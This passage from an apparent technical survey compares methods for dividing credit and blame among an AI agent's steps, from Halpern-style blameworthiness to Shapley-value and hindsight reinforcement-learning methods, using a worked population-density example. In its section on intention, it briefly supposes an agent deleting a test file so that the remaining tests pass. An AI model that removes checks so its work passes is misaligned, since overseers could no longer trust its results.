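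The degree of blame also depends on whether we calculate it before or after seeing the outcome. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Before anyone is ill, the spraying adds 10 percentage points to the risk, which is worth $30 if a cold costs $300. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a 1/3 chance that the spraying made the difference, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3, worth $100. A person who rates a finished run already knows the outcome, which the agent could not know when it acted.

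### Blameworthiness and intention

The degree of blame leaves out what else the agent could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, make this central. To judge an action a against an alternative a′, they first calculate how much more likely a made the bad outcome:

δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′)).

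If the alternative would have cost more, they reduce the blame:

blameworthiness = δ × (K − extra cost of a′) / K.

K is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger K is, the less costs matter. The final figure is the highest value that any alternative yields. Costs explain why we don't blame someone for refusing to die to save a stranger, even though the refusal made the stranger's death certain.

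In the failed version of our task, suppose the agent's only alternative to the first source was to skip it. Using the source lowered the chance of failure from 0.6 to 0.4, so the agent's blameworthiness is 0, even though the failed fetch has a degree of responsibility of 1. Suppose instead that the agent could have chosen a source that works 90% of the time. The chance of failure would then have been 0.24, so choosing the worse source has a blameworthiness of 0.16. If the better source was slower, and we set K so that the extra time halves the blameworthiness, it falls to 0.08.

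Blameworthiness suits an agent that acts under uncertainty better than the other measures do, because it depends on the choice and not the luck that followed. It measures whether a step raised the chance of success, and so resembles the advantage in reinforcement learning. The main difference is that the advantage compares a step with what the agent usually does, whereas blameworthiness compares it with the best the agent could have done. If an agent always picks the worse source, picking it again has an advantage of zero, but the agent is blameworthy every time. Degree of responsibility is still the better measure for finding what mattered in the actual run.

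Blameworthiness, like the degree of blame, depends on probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deliberately leave open whose probabilities to use, since they don't want to use those of a drunk driver who thought an accident unlikely.

For praise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare a good action with a default, often doing nothing, instead of with every alternative. Otherwise, someone who did nothing would deserve praise for a friend's survival just because they could have shot the friend. Under this account, an agent deserves more praise if the action required a sacrifice, and none if the agent didn't intend the outcome.

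Under their definition, roughly, an agent intends to affect something if it would have had no reason to prefer its action had that thing been settled regardless of what it did. Suppose an agent deletes a test file and the remaining tests pass. If it would have deleted the file even if the tests were going to pass anyway, perhaps to save space, it didn't delete the file in order to pass them. Intending to affect something also differs from intending a particular result. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend to kill the patient, even if the patient dies.

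To apply this definition, we need to know the agent's utilities (the values it puts on different results) and assume that it maximises them. Nobody has a list of these values for a language model. The reward used in training isn't a safe substitute, because a model may have learned to pursue something else.

Blameworthiness is also hard to apply to groups. Suppose a fish stock collapses because everyone overfished. If each person had good reason to believe that the others would overfish, each is barely blameworthy, since one person's restraint would have made little difference. Yet as a group they could have prevented the collapse, so the group's blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that degrees of responsibility might help divide the group's blameworthiness among its members. Other researchers have used the Shapley value.

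### Several agents and many causes

In a team, one agent may take several of the actions that caused an outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore start by adapting Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility to whole agents. For each cause, they divide the number of the agent's actions in it by the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. The agent's degree is the highest such ratio. This degree reflects only one cause, even though an agent that takes part in many causes had more power over the outcome.

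Their alternative is a family of weighted averages over every combination of a cause, the alternative actions that would have changed the outcome, and a contingency:

degree = Σ b × (m / k) / Σ b.

Here b is the weight of a combination, and m is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause. k is the number of actions in the cause and the contingency, excluding the agent's own actions in the contingency. We can choose the weights to count each cause once, or to also count each alternative action and each contingency. We can also give more weight to changes that would have improved the score more.

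The weights matter in the 0–0 card game that had 19 of these combinations. One agent could have won the game for the team in two ways by changing its card in the first round, and its partner could have done so in three. As Triantafyllou and colleagues took more of this information into account, most of the responsibility shifted to the partner.

Leaving the agent's own actions out of k prevents a backup plan from lowering the agent's responsibility. The assassin in the earlier example would have poisoned the victim's water at the second chance if not at the first. Under the older rule, this assassin's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the contingency contains a second action. An assassin who would have tried only once gets 1, so being more determined to kill reduces one's responsibility. Under the new rule, both get 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition guarantees that an agent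 can't lower its responsibility by adopting a policy that would make more mistakes in the counterfactual run.

The guarantee does little to help divide credit within a single agent's run. If one agent takes all the actions, k equals m for every cause, so the agent's degree is always 1 and doesn't distinguish between individual steps. We could treat each step as a separate agent, but the loophole would return. In the backup version, step 1 would get 1/2 because the agent was ready to try another source, so a sensible precaution would halve the credit for the step that worked.

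The maximum changes of 50% to 112% in their card games came from correcting the lists of causes, not from replacing the older scoring rule. That rule was the most sensitive to moving ineligible actions into the contingency, but removing non-minimal causes changed its scores in only 1 of 250 games, presumably because it already relies on the smallest causes.

### Does causation come in degrees at all?

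Some philosophers doubt that one event can be more of a cause than another. The dispute also matters outside philosophy. Sartorio's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* explains that prominent theorists of war argue that civilians aren't liable to attack because they typically contribute very little to an unjust war.

Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, responds to the objection that causation can't come in degrees because an event either is a cause or isn't. A belief is also either justified or not, yet some beliefs are better justified than others. In Demirtas's example, two people are asked to pick 1,000 apples. One picks 600 and the other 400, with equal effort. Both were needed to reach the total, but it is natural to say that the one who picked 600 contributed more.

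*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) starts from the NESS definition and generalises the Penrose–Banzhaf index of voting power to measure such contributions. The ordinary index counts the winning coalitions that would lose if a given voter left, then divides that count by the sum of the counts for all voters. In the original version of our task, three sets of steps are enough for success: steps 1 and 3, steps 2 and 3, and all three steps. Step 3 is necessary to all three sets and each fetch to only one, so the index gives 1/5 to each fetch and 3/5 to step 3. Unlike degrees of responsibility, these numbers add up to 1.

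The philosopher Alex Kaiserman takes a position in between. He holds that events cause an outcome together, and that only their contributions come in degrees. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute to Its Writing?*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) compare this to several people surrounding a tree. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did, since neither did it alone, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it.

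Sartorio argues in *More of a Cause?* (2019) that causation only appears to come in degrees. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg summarise the central puzzle in *Degrees of Token Causality* (2026). Two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. In one case either bullet would have been enough to kill, and in the other both were necessary. If contribution means being close to necessary, each assassin contributes more when both bullets are needed, but if it means being close to sufficient, each contributes more when either bullet is enough.

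The fetches raise the same problem. If the task required both of them, each working fetch would contribute more as measured by its degree of responsibility, which would rise from 1/2 to 1, but less as measured by the chance of success with one working fetch, which would fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

Baron and colleagues also argue that we don't need degrees of causation. If one factory pollutes a lake more than another, we can say that it caused more of the pollution without saying that it was more of a cause. A run that either passes or fails has no amount of success to divide, but we can still report whatever we would have used to measure the degree, such as how much a step raised the chance of success, and calling that number a degree of causation adds nothing.

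Their other argument is that no overall ranking of causes could do what people want it to do. Causes may rank differently on necessity, sufficiency, effort and other aspects, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can meet four plausible conditions: it works for any rankings, respects unanimous agreement, compares two items without regard to a third, and doesn't let one ranking always decide. This argument is weaker when we have numerical scores, because a weighted sum of them can meet all four conditions, although someone then has to justify the weights and the scales.

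Illari and colleagues reply that degrees of causation can be useful even if there is no unique way to measure them. A patient whose blood sugar fell too low may know that exercise, insulin and breakfast were all causes, but to prevent it next time, they need to know which contributed most. Nutritionists use competing scores for the quality of a diet and still agree that poor diets cause disease. Illari and colleagues also cite experiments in which people give consistent, graded judgements about particular causes. But they agree with Sartorio and with Baron and colleagues that degrees of causation can't settle degrees of moral responsibility.

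This reply gives a developer enough reason to use a number, but not to choose any particular one. Someone still has to decide how to credit a fetch when another fetch would have been enough. It could get less credit because it was less necessary, or more because it needed less help.

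## How does the Shapley value divide credit among steps?

The Shapley value gives a fetch less credit if another fetch would have been enough. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns by cooperating. To use it, we need to know what each smaller group, called a coalition, would achieve on its own. We then imagine the players joining one at a time, record how much each one adds, and average each player's additions over every possible order.

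If the players are the steps of a run, the share of step i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ].

The sum covers every coalition S that doesn't contain step i. n is the total number of steps, |S| is the number of steps in S, and v(S) is what S achieves. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the steps in S, and no others, come before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only division with these four properties. Efficiency means that the shares add up to v(all steps) − v(no steps). Symmetry means that two steps get the same share if they add the same amount to every coalition. The null-player property means that a step that never adds anything gets 0. Additivity means that if a run has two scores, such as one for accuracy and one for speed, dividing each score separately and adding the shares gives the same result as dividing the sum of the scores.

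*SAVOIR* (2026), which divides credit among the utterances in a conversation, lists all four properties. Some papers leave out additivity, but the other three don't uniquely determine the Shapley value, because the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index has them too. That index gave 1/5 to each fetch and 3/5 to the calculation in the population-density task.

Suppose first that an absent step in that task counts as failed. A coalition succeeds only if it contains step 3 and at least one fetch. Step 3 turns failure into success whenever at least one fetch comes before it, which happens in four of the six orders. Step 1 does so only in the order 3, 1, 2, and step 2 only in the order 3, 2, 1. The Shapley values are therefore 1/6 for step 1, 1/6 for step 2 and 2/3 for step 3.

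If the task needed both fetches, each step would get 1/3, so needing only one halves each fetch's credit. With ten interchangeable sources, each fetch would get 1/110 and the calculation 10/11.

### What replaces an absent step

Counting an absent step as failed is only one possible baseline. We could instead redraw the step from the agent's own policy, so that an absent fetch still works half the time and an absent calculation 80% of the time. A coalition's worth is then the chance of success when we keep its steps as they were and redraw the rest:

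| Steps kept | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| none | 0.6 |
| one fetch | 0.8 |
| both fetches | 0.8 |
| calculation | 0.75 |
| calculation and at least one fetch | 1 |

Step 1 adds 0.2 if it joins first, 0.25 if only step 3 has joined before it, and nothing otherwise. The first case covers two of the six orders and the second covers one (3, 1, 2), so its share is (2 × 0.2 + 0.25) / 6, or about 0.108. Step 2 gets the same share. Step 3 adds 0.15 in two orders and 0.2 in the other four, so its share is about 0.183. The shares add up to 0.4, the difference between this success and the 0.6 chance of success at the start.

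The calculation now gets less than twice as much credit as a fetch, down from four times as much. The agent usually gets the calculation right, so a correct one is a smaller improvement on its usual performance.

The baseline also determines whether any step can get blame. In the failed version, every share is 0 if absent steps count as failed, because all coalitions have the same value. If absent steps count as successful, each failed fetch gets −1/2 and the calculation gets 0. If we redraw absent steps, each fetch gets about −0.342 and the calculation gets 0.083. The correct calculation gets credit even though the run failed, because it would have helped if a redrawn fetch had worked.

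In the backup version, we also have to decide how the agent would respond if a step were absent. We take steps 1 and 3 as the players, since the agent never tried step 2, and count absent steps as failed. If the agent turns to the second source whenever step 1 is absent, step 1 adds nothing and step 3 gets all the credit. If we hold fixed that the agent didn't try the second source, each step gets 1/2. The formula is the same in both cases. We make the causal judgement when we choose v, which has to specify what would have happened without certain steps.

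*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) makes this explicit by defining a coalition's worth through interventions on a causal model. Other methods use the Shapley name but calculate something simpler. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) removes one agent at a time from a team's finished run and measures how much the reward falls. The paper presents this method as an approximation of the Shapley value, but the method is in effect the but-for test. On our original run, it would give each fetch 0 and the calculation 1.

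### Steps that join in any order

The calculation can "join" before the fetches, even though it happened after them, because the orders are only a way of averaging over coalitions. But some coalitions are hard to make sense of. Suppose an agent creates a file at step 2 and edits line 30 of it at step 40. If we redraw step 2, there may be no line 30, and it is unclear what keeping step 40 would mean.

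*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), which concerns explanations of a model's predictions, drops the symmetry property and counts only some orders, such as those in which causes come before their effects. If we add the steps of our run in the order they happened and redraw absent steps, the shares are 0.2, 0 and 0.2. When only this order counts, each step's share is its advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. The second fetch gets nothing because the agent already had the figure. If we instead add the steps in reverse, the first fetch gets nothing and the second gets 0.25.

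*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) suggests that the asymmetric version may be preferable when there is a clear order in time, and cites evidence that people give most of the credit or blame to the root cause. One drawback it notes is that adding a causal link with zero strength can change the shares, because the link rules out some of the orders. As with Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition, two equally useful fetches would get equal credit only if the agent launched them together.

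### Dividing a group's blame

The Shapley value also appears in theories of causation and blame. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness, each person who overfishes when everyone else does too gets almost no blame. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) address this in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* by first calculating the blameworthiness of the group. They measure how much less likely the bad outcome would have been if the members had coordinated, and reduce that amount according to what coordination would have cost. They do this for every subgroup, then use the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blameworthiness among its members.

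One argument for the Shapley value uses strong monotonicity in place of the null-player and additivity properties. Strong monotonicity means that if a person adds at least as much to every subgroup's blameworthiness in one situation as in another, the person's own blame must be at least as high in the first situation. In 1985, Peyton Young proved that only the Shapley value combines this property with efficiency and symmetry.

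Friedenberg and Halpern's main example is a committee of seven that rejects a good bill, which needed four votes to pass. One member who voted no had believed that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes. The member also believed that any n members could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100n, and that changing the member's own vote would cost a further 2,000. Given these beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is about 0.390 and the member's share is 0.073. If changing the vote would have cost only 500, the member's share rises to 0.120, but the group's blameworthiness stays the same. A member with the original beliefs who voted yes still gets a share of 0.022, because they could have pressured the others.

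Friedenberg and Halpern allow each agent only one action and leave sequences of actions for future work. Their method would also need changes before it could divide blame among a single agent's steps, because steps can't coordinate with each other.

They also discuss an objection to efficiency. The philosopher David Cooper compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and can't be divided among them. Similarly, a correct population figure and a correct calculation are each worth nothing alone. Splitting the credit equally between them seems fair, but it doesn't measure anything that either contributed separately.

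### Scoring text with parts missing

Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards, or *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), applies the Shapley value to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. The reward model gives each response a single score at its end. SCAR divides that score among the response's tokens, phrases or sentences.

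Cao and colleagues score a coalition of phrases by replacing the other phrases with blanks and running the reward model on what remains. N units form 2^N coalitions, which is too many to score for a long text, so they use an approximation called the Owen value. It groups the units by grammatical structure and, when crediting a unit, treats every group other than its own as wholly present or wholly absent. The number of scores then grows with the square of N. On a summarisation task, 1,000 training steps took 48 hours of GPU time with tokens as units and 7 hours with phrases.

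The language model gets each unit's share at the end of that unit. Cao and colleagues mix these rewards with the original one:

reward = α × (share of the unit just finished) + (1 − α) × (final score, at the end only).

They also keep the usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They set α to 0.8 or 1, depending on the task. At 0.8, a response that scores 10 has 8 points spread over its units and 2 at the end.

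Cao and colleagues prove that this mixed reward and the original have the same optimal policies. The proof uses only efficiency, the property that the shares add up to the original score, which means every complete response receives the same total as before. The theorem would also hold for a rule that gave the whole score to the first word, so it is not evidence that the Shapley shares are the right ones.

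The case for SCAR therefore depends on the experiments, in which Cao and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on three tasks. These are the average scores on test data, according to the reward models:

| Task | Score at the end | Score spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

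Spreading the score evenly gives no information about which words mattered, yet it helped a little on two tasks. SCAR's gains were much larger, which suggests that its shares do contain this information. A separate language model used as a judge chose SCAR's summaries over those from standard training 61.2% of the time, and another chose its answers to instructions 56.3% of the time. These margins are more modest than the differences in reward.

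The score of a text with blanks is harder to interpret. The reward model was trained on complete responses, so it may react to the gaps as well as to the missing content. In one of the film reviews, the scenes were "initially disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a "deeply powerful and moving story". The word "moving" gets +4.0, which seems reasonable, but "sit" gets −1.8 while "disturbing" gets only −0.5. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes partial texts get meaningful scores, and that this assumption fails for a checker that looks only at the final answer. They write that the ideal method would keep the coalition's units and resample the others from the policy.

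The problem would be worse for an agent. If we blank out the first fetch in the record of our run, the correct density still appears at the end, so a judge would probably still approve the run. This would test whether the judge needed to see the fetch, but the causal question is whether the agent needed to make it.

### Replaying a run with some actions replaced

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, define a coalition's worth by replaying the run. They build on a general framework for attributing an outcome to its causes, which Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) set out in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*. The players are the agent's actions, and a coalition Z is the set of actions we replace. Its worth is the natural total effect:

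f(Z) = expected value of [ Y(u) − Y(u, with the actions in Z replaced) ].

Y is the return and u stands for all the chance factors behind the run. "Natural" means we use only values of u that fit what actually happened, so the counterfactual run keeps the actual run's luck as far as possible. The replacement actions come from a baseline policy. Earlier we counted the steps we kept, and here we count the actions we replace, but this doesn't change the Shapley values.

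To simulate the counterfactual run, we start from the same situation and go through the steps in order:

- If the action is in Z, we draw a new one from the baseline policy.
- If the action isn't in Z and the state is the same as in the actual run, we reuse the actual action.
- If the action isn't in Z but the state has changed, we draw a new one from the agent's policy.

We treat the environment similarly. If the state and action both match those in the actual run, we reuse the actual next state and reward. Otherwise, we sample new ones.

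This rule assumes that chance factors in different situations are independent. Li and colleagues point out that any standard task has a causal model in which they are independent and the best policy is the same. But another model with the same probabilities could imply different counterfactuals. A website that was up all morning would presumably still have been up if the agent had worded an earlier search differently, but the rule would redraw its status at random.

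We can apply the rule to our original run by treating each step's success or failure as the agent's action, using the agent's own policy as the baseline and letting the state include all earlier results. If we replace step 1, the new fetch works half the time and the rest of the run stays as it was. Otherwise the state has changed, so we redraw steps 2 and 3 as well, and the chance of success falls to 0.4. The overall chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Replacing step 2 lowers the chance only to 0.9, because the agent already has the figure and the only risk is that a redrawn calculation goes wrong. Completing the calculation gives step 1 nearly six times as much credit as step 2:

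| Treatment of absent steps | Original: steps 1, 2, 3 | Backup: steps 1, 3 | Failed: steps 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failed | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Redraw, keeping the other results | 0.108, 0.108, 0.183 | 0, 0.2 | −0.342, −0.342, 0.083 |
| Li and colleagues' rule | 0.242, 0.042, 0.117 | 0.05, 0.15 | −0.3, −0.3, 0 |

(In the backup version, the agent tries the second source whenever the first fails.)

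The rule improves the failed version's result because the calculation no longer gets credit. Changing either fetch changes the state, so we redraw the calculation whether or not it is in Z. But in the backup version, step 1 gets 0.05 even though success was equally likely without it. Replacing step 1 can force us to redraw a calculation that went right, so step 1 gets part of that calculation's credit.

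### What counts as a cause

Li and colleagues propose four criteria for assigning credit:

1. Causal admissibility: an action that isn't a cause gets no credit.
2. Causal power: an action that is a cause gets some credit, positive or negative.
3. Causal normality: if two actions have equal effects, the one that improves on more probable alternatives gets more credit.
4. Causal effect scaling: with the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

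The third criterion means that an agent gets little credit for something it would nearly always have done anyway.

Their notion of a cause is much broader than Halpern and Pearl's. An action is a cause if the return depends on it under some setting of the other actions and some values of the chance factors. The setting need not leave the actual process intact, which part (b) of the older Halpern–Pearl definitions was meant to ensure. Billy's throw is therefore a cause of the bottle shattering, because it would have mattered if Suzy hadn't thrown. Writing a script that the agent never runs is also a cause of success, because the script might have been needed. Li and colleagues note that the major definitions of causation require some dependence of this kind, but those definitions add further conditions that rule out such cases.

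The first criterion thus guarantees zero credit only for actions that could never have mattered. The method gives the other actions varying amounts of credit. Writing the script, for example, would get little if the agent hardly ever runs such scripts, whereas Halpern and Pearl's later definitions don't count it as a cause. The method also can't hold fixed a fact such as "Billy's rock didn't hit", because its coalitions contain only actions.

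Li and colleagues say that their credits meet all four criteria, but the credits can fail the second. Suppose a task succeeds if two steps use the same date format. The agent always uses the British format, and the baseline policy always uses the American one. The task fails if we replace one step but succeeds if we replace both. Each step therefore has an effect of 1 if we replace it first and −1 if we replace it second. These effects average to 0, so each step gets no credit even though it is a but-for cause of success. In their proof, Li and colleagues wrongly assume that a sum with one non-zero term must be non-zero.

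### Whether the best policy stays the same

Li and colleagues also prove that replacing the original rewards with these credits doesn't change the best policy. By efficiency, the credits in a run add up to its return minus the return of a run with every action replaced. This second return doesn't depend on which actions the agent chose, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update.

In their training experiments, the baseline is the agent's own policy. The expected total credit is then zero for every policy, because we are comparing the policy with itself, so maximising that total would not favour any policy over another. In this case, the theorem's argument works only if we hold the baseline fixed while calculating each update.

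The rule for replaying runs also affects how much each step influences training. With the agent's own policy as the baseline, a step's average credit is its advantage multiplied by the chance that the counterfactual run reaches it in the same state. For a language model, the state is all the text so far, and redrawing any earlier step almost always changes that text. The state at the t-th step then matches only if no earlier step is in Z, which happens in 1/t of the orders, so the fiftieth step would get about a fiftieth of its advantage. The credit would still have the right sign on average, but late steps would influence training much less than early ones.

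### Skill or luck

Li and colleagues' main illustration is a task called SkillLuck. The agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, the reward is a coin toss that the agent can't influence. The actions in between have no effect. A good method should credit both the first and last actions for a success on the skill branch, and give the last action no credit on the luck branch.

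Suppose the agent chooses every action at random and the reward isn't discounted. After a success on the skill branch, the first action gets 1/8 and the last gets 3/8. On the luck branch, the last action gets 0 and the first action's credit averages 0 over many tosses. A single lucky win still gives the first action some credit, but losses in other runs cancel it out. According to Li and colleagues, none of the prominent methods they tested credited both actions correctly. These included several hindsight methods, which assign an action credit based on what happened after it, and RUDDER, which tracks changes in a predicted return.

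In the training experiment, the researchers ran each method 50 times on a 100-step task. Several of the ten existing methods matched or beat the new one when the rewards had no noise, but the new method did better than all ten when random noise of standard deviation 3 was added to every reward. The new method compares two versions of a run that share much of the same noise, so the noise largely cancels.

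The second training task, Combinatorial Lock, requires up to 25 correct actions in a row and offers a smaller reward for giving up at any point. Every training run began with one example of a perfect solution. The existing methods all failed once the chain had 15 steps. The new method worked on longer chains, but only when the researchers also made it revisit the parts of past runs with the largest credits, and its performance fell on the longest chains. It needed fewer real runs, but it simulated 16 counterfactual runs for each real one, so it didn't reduce the total amount of simulation.

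The third example, which involved no training, shows how much the baseline matters. In DoorKey, an agent on a five-by-five grid must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes 13 steps. If the baseline is an agent that acts at random, all 13 steps get similar credit. If the baseline agent heads for the goal but ignores walls and doors, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because the baseline agent would have taken them anyway. The credit goes to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline agent would not have made.

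All these tasks are much smaller than those of a language-model agent. DoorKey has 400 possible states, and the other two have only two actions at each step. Li and colleagues leave tests on Atari games and simulated robots for future work. Their method also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which is often unavailable when an agent has sent an email or changed a live website.

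## How do reinforcement-learning methods spread a return over steps?

Most reinforcement-learning methods estimate the agent's chance of success at each point in a run and credit each step with the change in that chance, without needing to replay the run. In the original version of the population-density task, the chance starts at 0.6 and is 0.8, 0.8 and 1 after the three steps, so the steps get 0.2, 0 and 0.2. These credits equal the steps' Shapley shares when the steps are added only in the order they happened.

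The only reason step 2 gets no credit is that it came second. Order also affects blame. When both fetches fail, the chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and then to 0, so the second failure gets twice as much blame as the first. In the backup version, step 1 gets no credit because the agent was just as likely to succeed without it.

Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, give the general formula for the change at each step:

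δ = reward + γ × (value after the step) − value before it.

Here γ is a discount factor of at most 1, which gives later rewards less weight. A neural network called a critic estimates the values. Many algorithms also credit a step with the δ of every later step, multiplied by γλ for each step of delay, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. One of them is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is commonly used for training on human feedback. Without discounting, λ = 0 gives the credits above, while λ = 1 gives each step the final return minus the value before it, which is 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Step 2's credit in this run therefore depends on λ, which has nothing to do with what the step did. Over many runs the difference disappears because good and bad luck in later steps cancel out, and a working second fetch gets an average credit of 0 under either setting.

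### Credit as a change in a prediction

Critics learn slowly when the only reward comes at the end of a long run. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by moving the reward to earlier steps. It calls two tasks return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. Return-equivalent tasks have the same best policies, so moving rewards between steps doesn't change which policies are best as long as the totals stay the same.

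Ideally, the expected total of the remaining rewards would be zero after each step, so the agent would never have to look ahead. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when each step's expected reward equals the change in expected return since the previous step. In our task, step 1 would also receive the 0.6 that the agent could expect at the start, so the rewards would be 0.8, 0 and 0.2.

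RUDDER finds these rewards by using completed runs to train a network with a memory. After every step, the network predicts the final return, and the step's reward is the change in that prediction. If the last prediction doesn't match the actual return, an extra reward at the end makes up the difference.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues added this method to PPO and tested it on 52 Atari games. It ended with higher average scores than PPO alone on 29 games and lower ones on 23. The gains were largest in games with long delays. In Bowling, for example, the method moved the rewards to the actions that steered the ball into the pins.

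A good predictor can still credit the wrong step. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug and then runs the tests, which pass. The prediction jumps when the results appear, so that step gets the credit, even though the fix made the tests pass. Over many runs this error averages out, because failed tests lower the prediction, but it remains in the individual run.

Hidden common causes produce errors that don't average out. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the example of a coach watching an athlete. Suppose healthy players shoot more often and score more often. A coach who can't observe their health will overestimate how much shooting helps. The athlete doesn't make this mistake, because they know their own health. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own runs is in the athlete's position. The risk arises when a predictor learns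 from another agent's runs, or from records that omit something the agent saw.

A predictor can also miss a cause. If the population figure is still visible at the end of the record, the network can make an accurate final prediction without using the fetch. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem "explaining away" and reduce it by giving the network the differences between consecutive states, so that late inputs don't repeat everything that came before. They acknowledge that their method can still create spurious rewards and that the network has trouble with very long sequences.

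### Reasoning back from the outcome

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) compares how likely an action was when the agent chose it with how likely it looks once we know what followed:

ratio = P(action, given the state and a later event) / P(action, given the state).

If the action had no effect on the later event, the ratio is 1. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the method doesn't update such actions, whereas simpler methods reinforce whatever came before a reward. A network can learn the ratio's numerator from past runs by predicting each action from the state in which it was taken and a later state.

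In our task, the first fetch works in half of all attempts but in two-thirds of successful ones, so its ratio for success is 4/3. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the chance of success after a working fetch (0.8) divided by the chance at the outset (0.6).

The original method mainly uses later states as the event. This causes problems for language-model agents, because their state is text that includes a record that the first fetch worked. Given that text, the probability that the fetch worked is 1, so the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. Any step in the record looks essential, because the record would have been different without it. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) prove in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that in such cases the method is equivalent to REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that credits every action with all the reward that follows it.

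Their own method, COCOA, uses the reward as the later event and subtracts 1 from the ratio, so the coefficient is positive if the action made the reward more likely. In our run the coefficients are 1/3, 0 and 1/4. Step 2 gets 0 because a figure was already available, so success was no more likely when the second fetch worked.

Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA on a task in which an agent can pick up a key, then collects apples of varying value, and 100 steps later can use the key to reach a treasure. Even with exact ratios, the older method did barely better than REINFORCE. The state records whether the agent has the key, so the method credited picking up the key for the apples too. COCOA solved the task almost immediately. It did worse when one kind of apple had the same value as the treasure, because it couldn't distinguish the two rewards. A version that learned to recognise the rewarding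 objects still worked. A user's approval could cause similar confusion, since it looks the same whether the user liked the answer or how quickly it came.

Ramesh and colleagues found that COCOA still uses REINFORCE for the reward that immediately follows an action, which makes training noisy if those rewards are random. Extending the ratio to immediate rewards cut the variance of the update from 5.99 to 0.11 in a test with two actions. If a person gives one verdict at the end, this extension affects only the last step. They also found that an ordinary critic is preferable when informative feedback comes soon after the action.

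*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the outcome to the language model's prompt and measures how probable the action then becomes, which avoids training a separate network. This takes little compute, but the probability reflects the model's estimate of what leads to success, which may differ from what successful runs actually contained.

COCOA gives a working first fetch the same coefficient after any success, whether or not the second fetch also worked. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, take more account of the particular run. In their example, Alice plays football badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. Ordinary training would reinforce Alice's mistakes. If we include Megan's skill when calculating the expected result, the win is no surprise and Alice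 gets little credit for it:

credit = return − expected return, given the state and the luck.

"Luck" must not include anything that reveals the agent's own action. Otherwise the expected return could match the actual one, and the agent would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues therefore train one network to summarise the run and another to predict the action from the summary. They train the first network to produce summaries that predict the return, with a penalty for summaries that help the second network predict the action.

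Their method quickly solved a version of the key task in which each apple was worth either 1 or 10 throughout a run. Ordinary training needed about 3 billion steps before the agent had an 80% chance of opening the door. But in a simpler task with almost no noise, the new method's performance dropped because the summary still contained some information about the action, so part of the agent's skill was counted as luck.

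When this method scores a step, it also counts later steps as luck. If we know that steps 2 and 3 went right, success was certain whatever happened in step 1, so step 1 gets 0. Step 2 also gets 0, because step 1 had already worked. When both fetches fail, each had a 0.5 chance of making the run succeed, so each gets −0.5. So when the luck is fully known, this method has the same flaw as the but-for test.

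| Method | Original: steps 1, 2, 3 | Backup: steps 1, 3 | Failed: steps 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value differences (λ = 0) | 0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0.2 | −0.2, −0.4, 0 |
| Return minus value (λ = 1) | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | −0.6, −0.4, 0 |
| Hindsight, given the full record | 1, 1, 0.25 | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0 |
| COCOA, given the reward | 0.33, 0, 0.25 | 0, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0 |
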